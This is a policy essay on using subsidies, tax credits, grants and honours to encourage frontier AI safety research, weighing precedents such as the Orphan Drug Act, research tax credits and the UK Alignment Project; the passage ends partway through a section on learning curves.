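# Subsidies, Government Purchasing and Recognition in Technology Policy: Historical Precedents for Frontier AI Safety

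## The case for rewards, and how to judge a precedent

Broadly, governments steer technology either by penalising what they do not want or by rewarding what they do. Rewards include research funding, government purchases, guaranteed markets and public honours. Using rewards this way is called incentive-based regulation, and governments have tried it on technologies as different as vaccines, solar panels and microchips, with very mixed results.

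Since 2025 a few American legal scholars have proposed the same treatment for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) proposes tax incentives to limit copyright infringement and "hallucinations", the false statements that AI systems present as fact. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), a law review article, proposes a tax credit for safety research, work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) makes the broadest proposal and relies heavily on past programmes, so much of its case depends on whether those programmes worked and whether AI companies resemble the firms they worked on.

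### Why companies spend too little on safety

The economic case for rewards starts with two gaps between what safety work earns a company and what it is worth to everybody. One also occurs with pollution. A factory owner pays for steel and labour but not for the harm done by dirty air, and so pollutes too much. Similarly, an AI company collects the revenue from a powerful system, but other people bear much of the loss when that system helps someone commit a crime.

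The other gap concerns knowledge. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) point out in *A Tale of Two Market Failures* that a firm which develops a new technique pays the whole cost but keeps only part of the benefit, sometimes very little, because others learn from the technique and patents protect it imperfectly. A published safety method is an extreme case, since any rival can read the paper and use the method for free.

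Some invented numbers show how the gaps add up. Suppose five AI companies compete, and a new method for catching dangerous behaviour costs 100 to develop. Each company that uses it saves 60 in repairs and lost customers, and its use by all five spares the public 400 in harm, for a total benefit of 700. But the company developing it would gain only its own 60, because its rivals keep their savings and no company gains from the harm spared to the public. Since 60 is less than the cost of 100, nobody develops it. Jaffe and colleagues, writing about pollution control, call such technology "doubly underprovided by markets".

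A research subsidy of a little over 40 would get this method invented, but it wouldn't ensure that companies use it. Many safety measures slow the user down or reduce performance, and a company in a hurry may leave out even one that does neither unless something makes it take the public's 400 into account. This is why Jaffe and colleagues recommend subsidizing clean technology alongside a charge or cap on emissions, and warn that technology policy gets expensive when governments use it in place of the charge or cap.

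Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability, meaning work that makes systems able to do more, as on safety. I would not rely heavily on that ratio to measure the shortfall, because much of the work does both.

The ratio depends on what counts as safety. A more concrete sign is that OpenAI publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, by Arbel's account, gave the team 1% to 2%.

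However, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) observe in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that companies competing to sell coding assistants may make their systems easier to control simply because programmers want tools that do what they ask. The underinvestment argument is therefore weak for faults that paying customers notice, though it remains strong for harms to third parties.

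### Rewards beside the other tools

A mandate requires companies to do something, such as test a system before release. Liability makes them pay for harm after it happens, and a tax charges them for each unit of whatever the government wants less of. All three put the cost on the company, while a reward puts it on the taxpayer.

Liability would also solve the invented example. If the five companies had to pay for the 400 in harm, in equal shares of 80, the developer would weigh 60 plus the 80 in avoided liability against a cost of 100 and go ahead, and the taxpayer would spend nothing. Liability works only if courts can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Bryan and Teodoridis add that the right level of liability is hard to set. Too much discourages useful experiments, since an inventor never collects the full social value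 of a breakthrough. Large rewards for breakthroughs without any liability encourage companies to race.

Mandates have a different weakness: regulators must know what to require. Bryan and Teodoridis note that the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, ran to over 100 pages but never mentioned large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, writing in the University of Chicago Law Review, predict that societies will use rewards more often in complex situations. Frontier AI is complex, but a prediction that governments will use rewards is not evidence that rewards work.

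Rewards fall into two types, depending on when the money arrives. Push funding, such as a research grant or tax credit, pays for effort before any result exists. Pull funding, such as a prize or purchase guarantee, pays only when somebody delivers a stated result. If the research fails, the government loses its money under push funding, whereas the company carries that risk under pull funding. But pull funding requires the company to find the money to start and the government to describe success in advance.

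### Catalytic regulation

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, uses the term "catalytic regulation" for a family of rewards meant to turn competition between AI companies towards safety. He argues that rewards are politically easier than mandates. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race with China and called for fewer rules, and he sees little support in Washington for mandates. Senators can back tax credits and purchasing preferences without having to defend restricting American firms. He also argues that nobody yet knows what a good mandate would contain, and that research encouraged by rewards could show this. Courts and regulators could later treat the resulting best practices as the standard of reasonable care.

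Arbel proposes four tools. One is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised work on rare diseases. He stresses that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He expects a safety credit to have the same effect on a research director deciding where to assign a team of engineers.

Users would also get a credit, perhaps 10% off the price of an AI service that an authorised body has certified as meeting a stated safety standard. The precedent is the American tax advantage for energy-efficient appliances, vehicles and buildings. Arbel says Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for it, so he thinks a credit for buyers could influence AI developers outside American jurisdiction.

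He calls the third tool market guarantees, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. Firms that showed leadership on safety would join an "AI Safety Charter" and receive priority in government purchasing, quicker security clearances, lighter paperwork and access to government data. Priority in purchasing is much weaker than a promise to buy. To deal with copying, he would let companies patent safety methods but require them to license the patents at modest rates.

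The last kind of reward is prestige. A presidential medal would go to perhaps three organisations a year, on condition that they publish some of their safety practices, and a public leaderboard would record who first solved recognised safety problems. The precedent is the Baldrige Award, a federal honour for quality management that carries no cash prize. Arbel thinks companies can game a tax credit but cannot reliably fake an achievement that their peers recognise.

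He concludes that the package has "positive expected value, with little downside", because the measures are cheap and do not rule out others. He does not see rewards as sufficient, however. AI Frontiers' author page, *Yonathan Arbel*, lists another essay in which he favours taxation and a government right to pause AI.

### Two objections

One objection is that rewards crowd out stronger measures. A legislature that has just passed a safety credit can claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies can ask it to wait for results. Galle (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Carrots*, finds that penalties are usually better than rewards, with some exceptions, and rejects using rewards as a substitute when politics has blocked regulation. His reason is that people who expect payment for stopping a harm have a reason to do more of it, or to withhold something useful until they are paid. An AI company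 that now publishes its safety methods for free might start withholding them until it can claim the credit.

Climate policy offers the best reply. Driesen and Popp (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Subsidies*, study the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, in which Congress offered clean-technology subsidies originally estimated at about $370 billion and set no general price on carbon. They accept that a carbon price would be more cost-effective. But governments had proved unwilling to set a high one, so the realistic alternative to subsidies was a weak policy or none. They also cite the argument that subsidies make clean technology cheaper, which lowers the cost of later regulation and helps justify stricter rules. Which side is right about AI depends on whether a serious mandate has a chance of passing, because a reward has little to crowd out if it doesn't.

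The other objection is that governments subsidise badly. In the 1950s researchers were pursuing dozens of types of nuclear reactor. Bryan and Teodoridis describe how the American government supported research and subsidised liability insurance, but also made unfamiliar designs harder to develop. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate nuclear power worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for efficiency or safety. Licensing rules contributed to this outcome along with the subsidies, so it is only partly evidence against rewards. It does show that public support can entrench whichever technology is furthest along, which in AI safety could mean today's testing methods.

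### What a reward really costs

The most common way to subsidise badly is to pay people for what they would have done anyway. Driesen and Popp list this among the standard drawbacks of subsidies, since some buyers would have made the same purchase without one. Such a payment is a windfall. Additionality is the share of the rewarded activity that would not have happened without the reward.

Suppose a government pays 10 to every company that runs a certain safety test, and four companies claim the money, three of which had already planned the test. The government has spent 40 to obtain one extra test, and 30 of that is windfall. In general, the cost of each real change is the reward divided by the additionality, which is the share of recipients that change their conduct because of the reward. Here that is 10 divided by one quarter, or 40. If only one recipient in twenty changes its conduct,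 the same reward costs 200 for each real change.

Relabelling, which means describing existing or other work so that it qualifies, raises the amount the government pays for each extra test. If four more companies present their ordinary quality checks as safety tests, the government pays 80 and still gets only one extra test.

Even 80 may be worth paying if the test prevents a disaster. A windfall also moves money from taxpayers to companies, so society as a whole loses less than the government's budget does. Still, calculating the expected value of a reward requires some estimate of additionality, and Arbel's essay does not include one.

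### Why precedents mislead

Past programmes could supply that estimate, if they resemble the case at hand. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with four technologies often cited as models for governing it, and each comparison is imperfect. Inspectors can track nuclear material and detect weapons tests, while the end products of AI development are digital files. The early Internet posed no obvious danger to life. American export controls on encryption software probably slowed its spread, but determined users got it anyway and American firms lost sales. Genetic engineers voluntarily halted some experiments in the 1970s, but they were a small community that broadly agreed on the risks, and AI researchers do not agree.

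Of the four cases, the Internet comes closest to being an example of rewards. The American government paid for the early research, was a key first customer, and left the design to others. Vermeer calls it a possible best case for partnership between government and industry. But of the four, it is also the one where safety mattered least at the start. The public money went into making the technology work, so the case only weakly supports a plan to pay for safety.

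Vermeer still draws on history, but he asks which features a precedent shares with AI and under what conditions those features would matter. He closes with a warning from the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". *Analysis of key AI analogies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that no precedent closely matches AI across the 50 or more features that matter for governing it.

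Precedents in any field can also mislead because people remember the programmes that worked. If a government ran twenty prize schemes and three succeeded, an advocate who cited only those three would be accurate but would give a badly wrong impression of the odds. Arbel presents rare-disease drugs, efficient appliances, vaccines and quality awards as successes, and he describes no government reward that failed. Even a real success can make the policy behind it look more effective than it was, because it is hard to tell how many of the approved drugs would have been developed without the credit.

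### Five tests for a precedent

The first question about any past programme is whether the government could measure what it was paying for. An inspector can see whether a car has a seat belt, and a meter can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses. There is no measure of AI safety this simple. Arbel himself reports that scores on many safety benchmarks, the standard tests of how AI systems behave, rise with general ability, so a company can look safer by building a more capable system.

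The next question is whether the reward was large relative to the firm's other income. Arbel argues that companies would not bother to divert "modest" safety subsidies into capability research, because they already have every reason to invest in it. But a subsidy too small to be worth abusing may also be too small to change a firm's decisions. Relabelling other work as safety research also takes little effort, since a firm need only describe it generously on a tax form.

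Judging a precedent also requires asking what would have happened without the reward. Arbel's opening example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let competitors use the design. Volvo profited from safety, but no government paid it to take these steps, so the example is not evidence that rewards work. If anything, it suggests that some firms would collect a windfall for safety measures they would have taken anyway.

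A fourth test is whether the programme could fail and be corrected without serious harm. Jaffe and colleagues recommend trying several policies and evaluating them systematically, which is sensible when a failure costs only money. But a dangerous AI system that was wrongly given a certificate could do damage before anyone withdrew the certificate. Vermeer describes a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology's harms are hard to see while it is easy to change, and the technology has become hard to change by the time they are clear.

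The last question is whether there was time. The orphan drug approvals that Arbel counts came over decades. American law did not require seat belts in new cars until nine years after Volvo's decision, and it took decades for most people to wear the three-point kind.

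## Paying for research: tax credits and grants

Tax credits and grants are the two main kinds of push funding, and they differ mostly in who chooses the research. With a grant, an official chooses projects from the applications, usually on expert advice. With a credit, the company chooses the project, does the work and claims the money on its tax return. Officials examine the claim closely only in an audit.

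### How a research credit works

A credit is worth more than a deduction of the same size. A deduction lowers a company's taxable income, while a credit lowers its tax bill. At the American corporate rate of 21%, a $100 deduction saves a company $21 and a $100 credit saves it $100.

The general American research credit dates from 1981. To calculate it, a company adds up its qualifying expenses, which Compute Law Blog lists as wages, supplies and computer rental. It subtracts a base amount, a rough estimate of what it would have spent anyway, and multiplies the remainder by a rate, generally 20% under the traditional method, according to Roberson, Donatello and DeSantis in *Research Credit Audits*. Compute Law Blog reports that most technology companies use a simpler version, with a rate of 14% and a base equal to half their average spending over the previous three years.

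Suppose a company spent 100 in each of the last three years and spends 120 this year. Its base is 50, so the credit is 14% of 70, or 9.8. It would have collected 7 if it had stayed at 100, so most of the payment is a windfall. The extra spending also raises the base for the next three years, which reduces the company's later credits by 1.4. The company therefore gains a net 1.4 for its additional 20 of research, a subsidy of 7%, half the advertised 14%. A base amount keeps the government from subsidizing a company's whole research budget, but tying the base to past spending weakens the incentive to spend more.

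Which expenses qualify matters for AI because computing is among the largest costs of AI research. A company can claim the cost of renting computers only if another firm owns and operates them off the company's premises and the company is not their main user. A laboratory that runs experiments in its own data centre, or on machines that a cloud provider reserves for it, may get a credit for its engineers' wages but not for the computing.

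Grants avoid this problem because the government can pay for whatever the project needs. They can also go to universities and charities, which owe little or no tax. And the government sets a grant programme's budget in advance, whereas the cost of a tax credit depends on how many companies claim it.

### The Orphan Drug Act

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposed safety credit copies a more specialised American credit for drugs that treat rare diseases. An earlier safety law helped create the need for the drug credit. Until 1962, a company had to show only that a new drug met minimal safety standards. Congress then required clinical trials to show that the drug worked, and a drug for a rare disease does not cost much less to develop than one for a common disease. By 1982, regulators had approved only 36 drugs for rare diseases, according to Yin's *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization*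 (2006). A survey for Congress found that companies sometimes left promising drugs undeveloped because they could not patent them or because trials would cost too much for such a small market.

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offered a tax credit of 50% of the cost of clinical trials. The credit had no base amount, so it applied to every qualifying dollar. The Act also gave an approved drug seven years of exclusivity, during which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. To qualify, a company had to show that it could not reasonably expect American sales to cover the cost of developing the drug. This was a direct test of additionality, since nobody would otherwise develop a drug that would lose money without help. But proving a future loss was difficult and expensive, and companies hardly responded.

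In 1984 Congress let companies qualify instead by showing that a disease had fewer than 200,000 American patients. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) reports that the health department's inspector general later called this ceiling arbitrary and based on estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. But a company could show that a disease fell below it by sending evidence on the number of patients to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. Once the FDA designated the drug an orphan, the company could claim the credit.

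American regulators approved ten drugs for rare conditions in the decade before the Act and 274 in the decade from 2006 to 2015. Half of all approved orphan drugs were the first of their class, a much higher rate than among other drugs, so companies were not just copying existing drugs. The cost grew as well. Yin's 2006 paper cites government projections of nearly $1 billion in credits over the next ten years, but the Treasury estimated that companies claimed $2.3 billion in 2017 alone. Congress cut the credit to 25% in that year's tax overhaul.

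### How many trials the Act added

Comparing approvals before and after 1983 would credit the Act with everything else that changed in medicine. Yin, an economist, needed a group of diseases that had gone through the same changes without the subsidy. He used a patient organisation's list of 1,177 uncommon diseases. The organisation had identified nearly all of them around the time of the Act, so companies could not have invented them to qualify. Of the 1,177, 1,023 stayed below 200,000 patients throughout and 148 stayed above. Yin counted the new clinical trials for each disease every year from 1981 to 1994. Trials suited his purpose better than approvals because a trial reflects a company's decision under that year's incentives, while an approval may reflect a decision made a decade earlier.

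In Yin's yearly counts, trials for the rare diseases rose from an average of 11 a year before 1984 to 72 a year afterwards. But trials for the comparison diseases, which got no subsidy, also rose, from 19 to 70, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the Act's effect. After allowing for this wider growth in drug research, he estimates that the Act increased new trials for established rare diseases by 68%.

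The estimate is imprecise, partly because only three years of data precede the change. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 2% to about 180%. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because Yin found a similar pattern in a separate comparison. Six diseases, including AIDS and multiple sclerosis, grew past 200,000 patients during the period and lost their eligibility. New trials for them then fell by about 30% relative to comparable rare diseases.

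The effect also faded. In the first three years new trials nearly tripled relative to the comparison group, but from the fourth year on they were only about 55% higher. Yin attributes the decline to companies first testing existing drugs. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, the later effect is too small to distinguish from zero. In the published version, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), Yin again concludes that the credit produced a sustained increase only for the more common rare diseases. A credit lowers the cost of research but does not raise revenue from the finished product, so it does little where there is hardly any market. However, the evidence for a sustained effect comes from only nine diseases, each with between 100,000 and 200,000 patients.

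Even if the 68% figure is exactly right, the Act paid for a lot of research that would have happened without it. Companies ran 168 trials for every 100 they would have run anyway, so if they claimed the credit on all of them, about 60% of the subsidized trials needed no subsidy. If each trial cost the same, a 50% credit on 168 trials cost the government as much as 84 whole trials and produced 68 extra ones. The government therefore paid about 1.24 times the full cost of each additional trial, much more than the half that a 50% credit seems to imply. That may still be good value for patients with no other treatment.

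### The credit and the monopoly

Exclusivity may also explain part of the increase. The same law that provided the tax credit gave the same drugs seven years of exclusivity, and companies could claim both from the same date. Comparing rare diseases with more common ones measures the effect of the law's incentives together and can't separate their effects.

Yin leaves exclusivity out of his model because, he argues, it protects a drug less broadly than a patent does and so adds little for drugs that already have patents. Later evidence makes this hard to accept for the years he studied. Bagley and colleagues cite a study which found that half of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994 had exclusivity that outlasted every patent on them. The share fell to 35% for drugs approved in the next decade and to 18% for those approved from 2005 to 2014. So exclusivity was probably worth most in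 the period the 68% estimate covers.

Evidence from Europe doesn't settle how much exclusivity contributes compared with the tax credit. Approvals also rose in the European Union, where a law of 2000 offers ten years of exclusivity and leaves financial support for research to member states. Exclusivity may explain much of the rise, but American tax policy also affects European approvals, because a company can develop a drug with the help of the American credit and then sell it in Europe. The American cut of 2017 would make a better test, since it halved the credit and left exclusivity alone, although the same overhaul changed many other business taxes.

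This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the Act for AI. A tax credit for safety research would reproduce the half of the package that lowers costs, but the other half, exclusivity, would be harder to reproduce. Exclusivity rewards a company only once it has a drug to sell, and a safety method usually has no separate market in which a monopoly would be profitable.

### Inventing rare diseases

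The 200,000-patient limit created another problem. A company with a drug for a common disease could seek approval for a narrow group of people with that disease, claim the credit, and then let doctors prescribe the drug to everybody else. Doctors may legally do this, although the company may not advertise such uses. Yin gives the example of Spheramine, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, which is not rare. The FDA accepted it as an orphan drug for late-stage patients, who numbered fewer than 200,000. Yin suggests the manufacturer may have expected it to help patients at every stage.

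By June 2003, 40% of the 1,228 drugs that the FDA had designated as orphans were for subdivided diseases of this sort. Some subdivisions are medically justified, since patients with the same disease may need different drugs. Yin calls the artificial ones balkanization, and to tell the two kinds apart he worked out where each should occur. A company chasing the credit has no reason to subdivide a disease that is already rare, but a strong reason to subdivide one with 250,000 patients. The reason is weaker for a disease with five million patients, because the company would be banned from advertising to anyone outside the approved group and would lose more in sales than the credit is worth.

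The data fit this pattern. The share of trials devoted to qualifying subdivisions rises sharply around 200,000 patients and declines steadily above 500,000. Drugs for subdivisions of common diseases were prescribed about three times as often as other orphan drugs approved for groups of similar size, and were less likely to contain a new active molecule. When the six growing diseases lost eligibility, trials for qualifying subdivisions of them almost quadrupled.

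Yin attributes about 269 new trials to the Act and classifies 67 of them, or 25%, as balkanization. Most of the 67 were real additional research, but on drugs with markets too large to deserve the subsidy. Companies would have run the other 28, about 10% of the 269, anyway under the name of the common disease. Yin treats both percentages as minimums. However, all 28 relabelled trials come from his calculation for the six diseases that crossed the threshold, which is weak evidence for a claim about the whole programme.

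*R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin 2009) finds that subdivided diseases account for half of the total research response, and that companies would have done 10% of the work on those drugs without the policy. These published figures imply that relabelling makes up 5% of the total response, about half the working paper's estimate. Yin calls the inefficiency modest. Anyone who quotes the 25% figure should add that it comes from an unpublished draft and that most of it is not relabelling.

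### When drugs no longer need the help

Bagley and colleagues have a more basic criticism, which applies even to companies that follow the rules honestly. The patient headcount is meant to identify unprofitable drugs, but over 35 years it has become a less reliable way to do so. In 2015 the median orphan drug in the United States cost nearly $100,000 a year, almost twenty times the median for other drugs. Kalydeco treats a subgroup of 4% to 5% of people with cystic fibrosis, which affects about 30,000 Americans, and its maker reported $700 million in revenue from it in 2016. At least eight orphan drugs sold more than $1 billion worldwide in 2014.

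Small markets can even protect profits. A generic manufacturer has little to gain from entering a market of a few thousand patients, especially if the original maker would respond by cutting its price. The original maker may therefore keep a monopoly long after its patents and exclusivity expire. Bagley and colleagues argue that in such cases the credit merely transfers money from taxpayers to the manufacturer. Genetic tests worsen the problem by making it easier to define small groups of patients who respond well to a drug and whose insurers will pay a lot for it.

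They accept that companies would develop fewer orphan drugs without the Act, but say that researchers have struggled to measure how many fewer. Congress dropped a test that aimed at the right drugs because companies could not use it. The test that replaced it, a patient count, is easy to use but has grown less accurate every year. The designers of a safety credit would face the same choice between accuracy and ease of use, but without a measure as simple as a patient count.

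### Relabelling in ordinary research credits

Drug companies had to persuade the FDA that a disease was rare before they received a subsidy, but general research credits often depend on the company's own description of its spending. Grant Thornton's *Revisiting the Research Credit for Startups* cites a 1984 estimate that in 1981, the US credit's first year, firms increased their qualified research spending by 21.3% while their nonqualified research spending fell. Some firms may have changed what they worked on, but they could have produced the same figures by reclassifying existing costs.

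China cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for firms that met certain conditions, including a minimum ratio of research spending to sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021) found that firms clustered just above this minimum. Their other administrative costs dropped at the same point, which suggests that firms had relabelled some of those costs as research. The economists estimate that relabelling made up about a quarter of reported research spending. They also found that part of the increase in research spending was real and that it raised productivity.

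Britain's tax authority checked a random sample of claims for research tax relief and estimated that error and fraud accounted for about a sixth of the relief's cost in 2020–21, and about a quarter in the scheme for smaller companies. These estimates measure claims that broke the rules, not how much of the research would have happened without the relief. They do show that a tax office can pay out a lot on invalid claims even when the relief covers research in general, which is easier to define than safety research.

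From tax year 2026, the IRS, the American tax authority, will require most claimants to give information about each project in an additional section of the research credit form, with exceptions for small businesses and small claims. This should make vague claims harder to sustain, but somebody who can judge what the projects are for still has to see the information.

### Two proposed credits for AI safety

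Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal has changed since its first version. The draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel 2025), combined a research credit, a credit for customers, escalating tax penalties for companies that break safety standards, and public research funded by the penalties. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, lists spending that would qualify: staff training, work on making systems behave as intended, tests against malicious attack, and research into how AI systems reach their decisions. In the draft, Eyal and Arbel conceded that nobody can measure safety spending precisely. They proposed starting with broad categories that an official can verify and refining them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research in the meantime.

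The article as published in 2026 has three mechanisms and no longer lists a separate penalty. Instead, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Recapture is easier to defend in a Congress that dislikes burdens on AI companies, but a reckless developer that never claimed the credit would have nothing to repay. The prospect of repayment might also give a company that did claim it a reason to keep quiet about a failure.

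The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has a simpler plan. In March 2025 it began pressing Republicans to put a safety credit into that year's budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The group's memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, sets the rate at 25% and names eight kinds of qualifying research, including protection against attacks, data privacy, and cooperation between people and AI. A company must spend more on such research than it did the year before, publish its findings, and keep a public policy for managing the risks of its systems. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

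Last year's spending determines whether a developer gets the credit, but not how much it gets. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a developer called Matrix with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying spending. The 25% rate applies to the whole $40 million, not just the increase over last year, so Matrix gets a $10 million credit.

If Matrix spent $39 million last year, an extra $1 million of safety research brings in $10 million. If it keeps its spending at $39 million, it gets nothing. The table compares this with other formulas for the same company, assuming that it spent $39 million in each of the previous three years and that all its spending qualifies. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

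| Formula | Company spends 39 | Company spends 40 | Paid for the extra 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed AI credit: 25% of everything, if spending rose | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 25% of the increase only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% of everything, as for orphan drugs | 9.75 | 10.00 | 0.25 |
| General research credit, simplified version | 2.73 | 2.87 | 0.14 |

The proposed formula gives a company a strong reason to increase its spending a little but almost no extra reason to increase it a lot, because each dollar of growth after the first earns 25 cents. A company whose whole budget is growing would qualify without changing its plans, and nearly all of its credit would be a windfall. On Haykel's own figures, the credit subsidises existing investment as well as new investment, although he says the condition prevents this.

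The formula also rewards uneven spending. A company that spends $40 million every year never qualifies, while one that alternates between $20 million and $60 million spends the same in total and collects $15 million every second year. A company could create some of this variation by choosing when to book large purchases of computing. If its spending stayed at $40 million, it could still get a $10 million credit by relabeling $1 million of existing privacy work as research. The Chinese tax cut had a similar cliff, and firms there relabeled ordinary costs. Paying only for spending above a fixed base would remove the cliff, although Congress would have to choose the base.

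The $10 million is also ambiguous, because Haykel calls it a "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income. Exempting $10 million from a 21% tax would save $2.1 million, a little over 5% of the company's safety spending. The memo plainly proposes a 25% credit, so this is probably loose wording, but a bill would need to specify either a credit or an exemption. A credit is also a problem for developers that lose money, because they owe no income tax for it to reduce. Haykel suggests that the government could pay them in cash or let them sell the credit to other firms.

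### Telling safety research from capability research

Arbel calls it "economically irrational" for companies to divert a modest safety subsidy into capability work, because they already have reasons to invest in capability and would risk their reputations. He adds that the proposal includes attestation and audits.

The argument has some force against one kind of abuse, since a company with billions to spend on more powerful systems does not need to divert $10 million from its safety team. But a company can also relabel work it already planned to do. Suppose it plans to spend $40 million on making its systems follow instructions reliably, because customers want that. It describes the project as alignment research, the usual name for work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and claims a credit of $10 million, which a company that cares about profit would be irrational to decline.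 No money has moved from safety to capability and nobody has necessarily lied, but taxpayers have paid a quarter of the cost of work that would have happened anyway.

An auditor could not reliably check such a claim by measuring whether the research made the system safer, because Arbel himself reports that safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The correlation doesn't prove that every project labeled as safety research is capability work, and some safety tests may not track capability at all.

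Yin found relatively little pure relabelling even though the drug credit covered half the cost of a trial, but this offers Arbel only limited support because Yin's model attributes the result to the sales a company would lose by relabelling. A company that sought approval for a narrow group of patients could not advertise its drug to the rest. In the model, if companies lost no sales this way, they would find it profitable to subdivide every common disease, however large. Calling an AI experiment "safety research" on a tax form loses no sales. The FDA also examined each designation before the company could claim the credit, whereas Narotzki notes that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI.

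The publication rule proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation is a better safeguard than the appeal to rationality. If a company must publish the research it claims the credit for, it has a reason not to claim for its most valuable capability research, because its rivals would read it. The rule also addresses the knowledge gap that justified a subsidy, since other companies could use the results. It works less well for research that has little commercial value or that the company would have published anyway. The memo also allows companies to redact findings for security reasons. This is sensible for dangerous information, but it gives companies a way to collect the credit while revealing very little.

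Another approach would revive the idea behind the 1983 drug test and pay only for safety research with no commercial use. This would in principle target the research companies neglect, but a company would have to prove that a method won't help sell its products, which looks at least as hard as proving that a drug will lose money. A workable credit would probably have to name a few narrow activities that an outsider can check, such as paying independent researchers to test a system. That would leave out much valuable work that nobody thought to list.

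### Grants: the Alignment Project

In a grant programme, the difficult judgement comes before the government pays out any money. The largest British example in this field is the Alignment Project, which the government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million and had expanded to £27 million by the time it announced the first awards. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about one in thirteen of the original applications.

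Many of the winners could not have used a tax credit. One is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is developing a system that proposes hypotheses and checks them with a separate component. Another is a group of economists from Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A credit goes to companies that already employ researchers and have tax to pay, so it would tend to strengthen the safety teams of the largest developers, which is what Arbel wants. But it does nothing for people outside those companies who may have different ideas or would be freer to publish bad news.

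Expert selection makes crude relabelling much harder, because applicants have to convince people who know the subject and are comparing hundreds of proposals. It does not remove the overlap between safety and capability. One funded project, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, studies a method of training AI systems whose results are easier to predict. Predictable training could make it easier to steer systems towards safe behaviour. The project will also test whether a related technical change speeds up training and improves performance, which would be useful for any AI developer to know. The reviewers may well have been right to fund it. But if experts reading full proposals choose work that serves both purposes, a tax inspector has little hope of separating safety research from capability research.

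Some grants are also windfalls, because the applicants would have found the money elsewhere. This is easier to measure for the Alignment Project than for any tax credit, because the project keeps a record of the applicants it turned down. The institute could use the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out as a comparison group, following them for a few years to see how many did the same research anyway. That would give at least a rough estimate of additionality. Reviewers presumably chose the better proposals, so the two groups would differ, but the comparison would be fairer than the before-and-after figures that people usually quote for the Orphan Drug Act.

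OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the programme, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business are also backers. The programme has therefore drawn private money into research that the companies do not control directly, which a tax credit for in-house work wouldn't do. But reviewers could come to avoid projects that would embarrass a funder. According to the institute, its own staff, the expert reviewers and the moderation board select the projects. Publishing the reasons for their decisions would help outsiders judge whether funders influence the selection.

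However, the programme's £27 million (about $35 million) is less than the yearly safety budget of the single imaginary company in Haykel's example. Outside researchers also often lack the computing power and the access to unreleased systems that some experiments need, and a grant alone does not give them that access. For work that only a developer's own staff can do, a grant programme depends on the developer agreeing to take part, whereas a tax credit pays the developer to do the work.

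A government that used both tax credits and grants would need a rule against paying twice for the same costs. The orphan drug credit already has such a rule. According to PolicyRisk's copy of the tax code, the credit excludes costs that a grant has covered, and a company can't use the same costs again for the general research credit. The Tax Adviser reports that a federal appeals court upheld a decision against a drug company that tried to ignore the overlap when it calculated its general credit.

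## Subsidising production and use: solar power, synthetic fuel and efficient appliances

Research credits and grants pay for work whose results are uncertain. Governments also subsidise products that already exist but cost too much, by paying for each unit made, sold or used. These subsidies increase output, which may be useful in itself, as clean electricity is, and may also lower the cost so that later buyers need less help or none.

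### How volume can lower cost

Factories improve with practice. Workers make fewer mistakes, engineers waste less material, and a larger market justifies larger machines. In many industries the improvement is fairly regular: each time total output since the beginning doubles, the cost of a unit falls by about the same percentage. Economists call this percentage the learning rate and the pattern a learning curve. The formula is

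C(x) = C₁ × (x / x₁)^(−b)

Here C₁ is the cost of a unit when total output has reached x₁, C(x) is the cost when it has reached x, and b sets how fast the cost falls. The learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b), so a rate of 20% means b is about 0.32. The table gives costs for a hypothetical solar panel that costs 100 once its makers have produced 1,000.

| Panels made so far | Unit cost, 20% learning rate | Unit cost, 10% learning rate |
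|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 2,000 | 80.00 | 90.00 |
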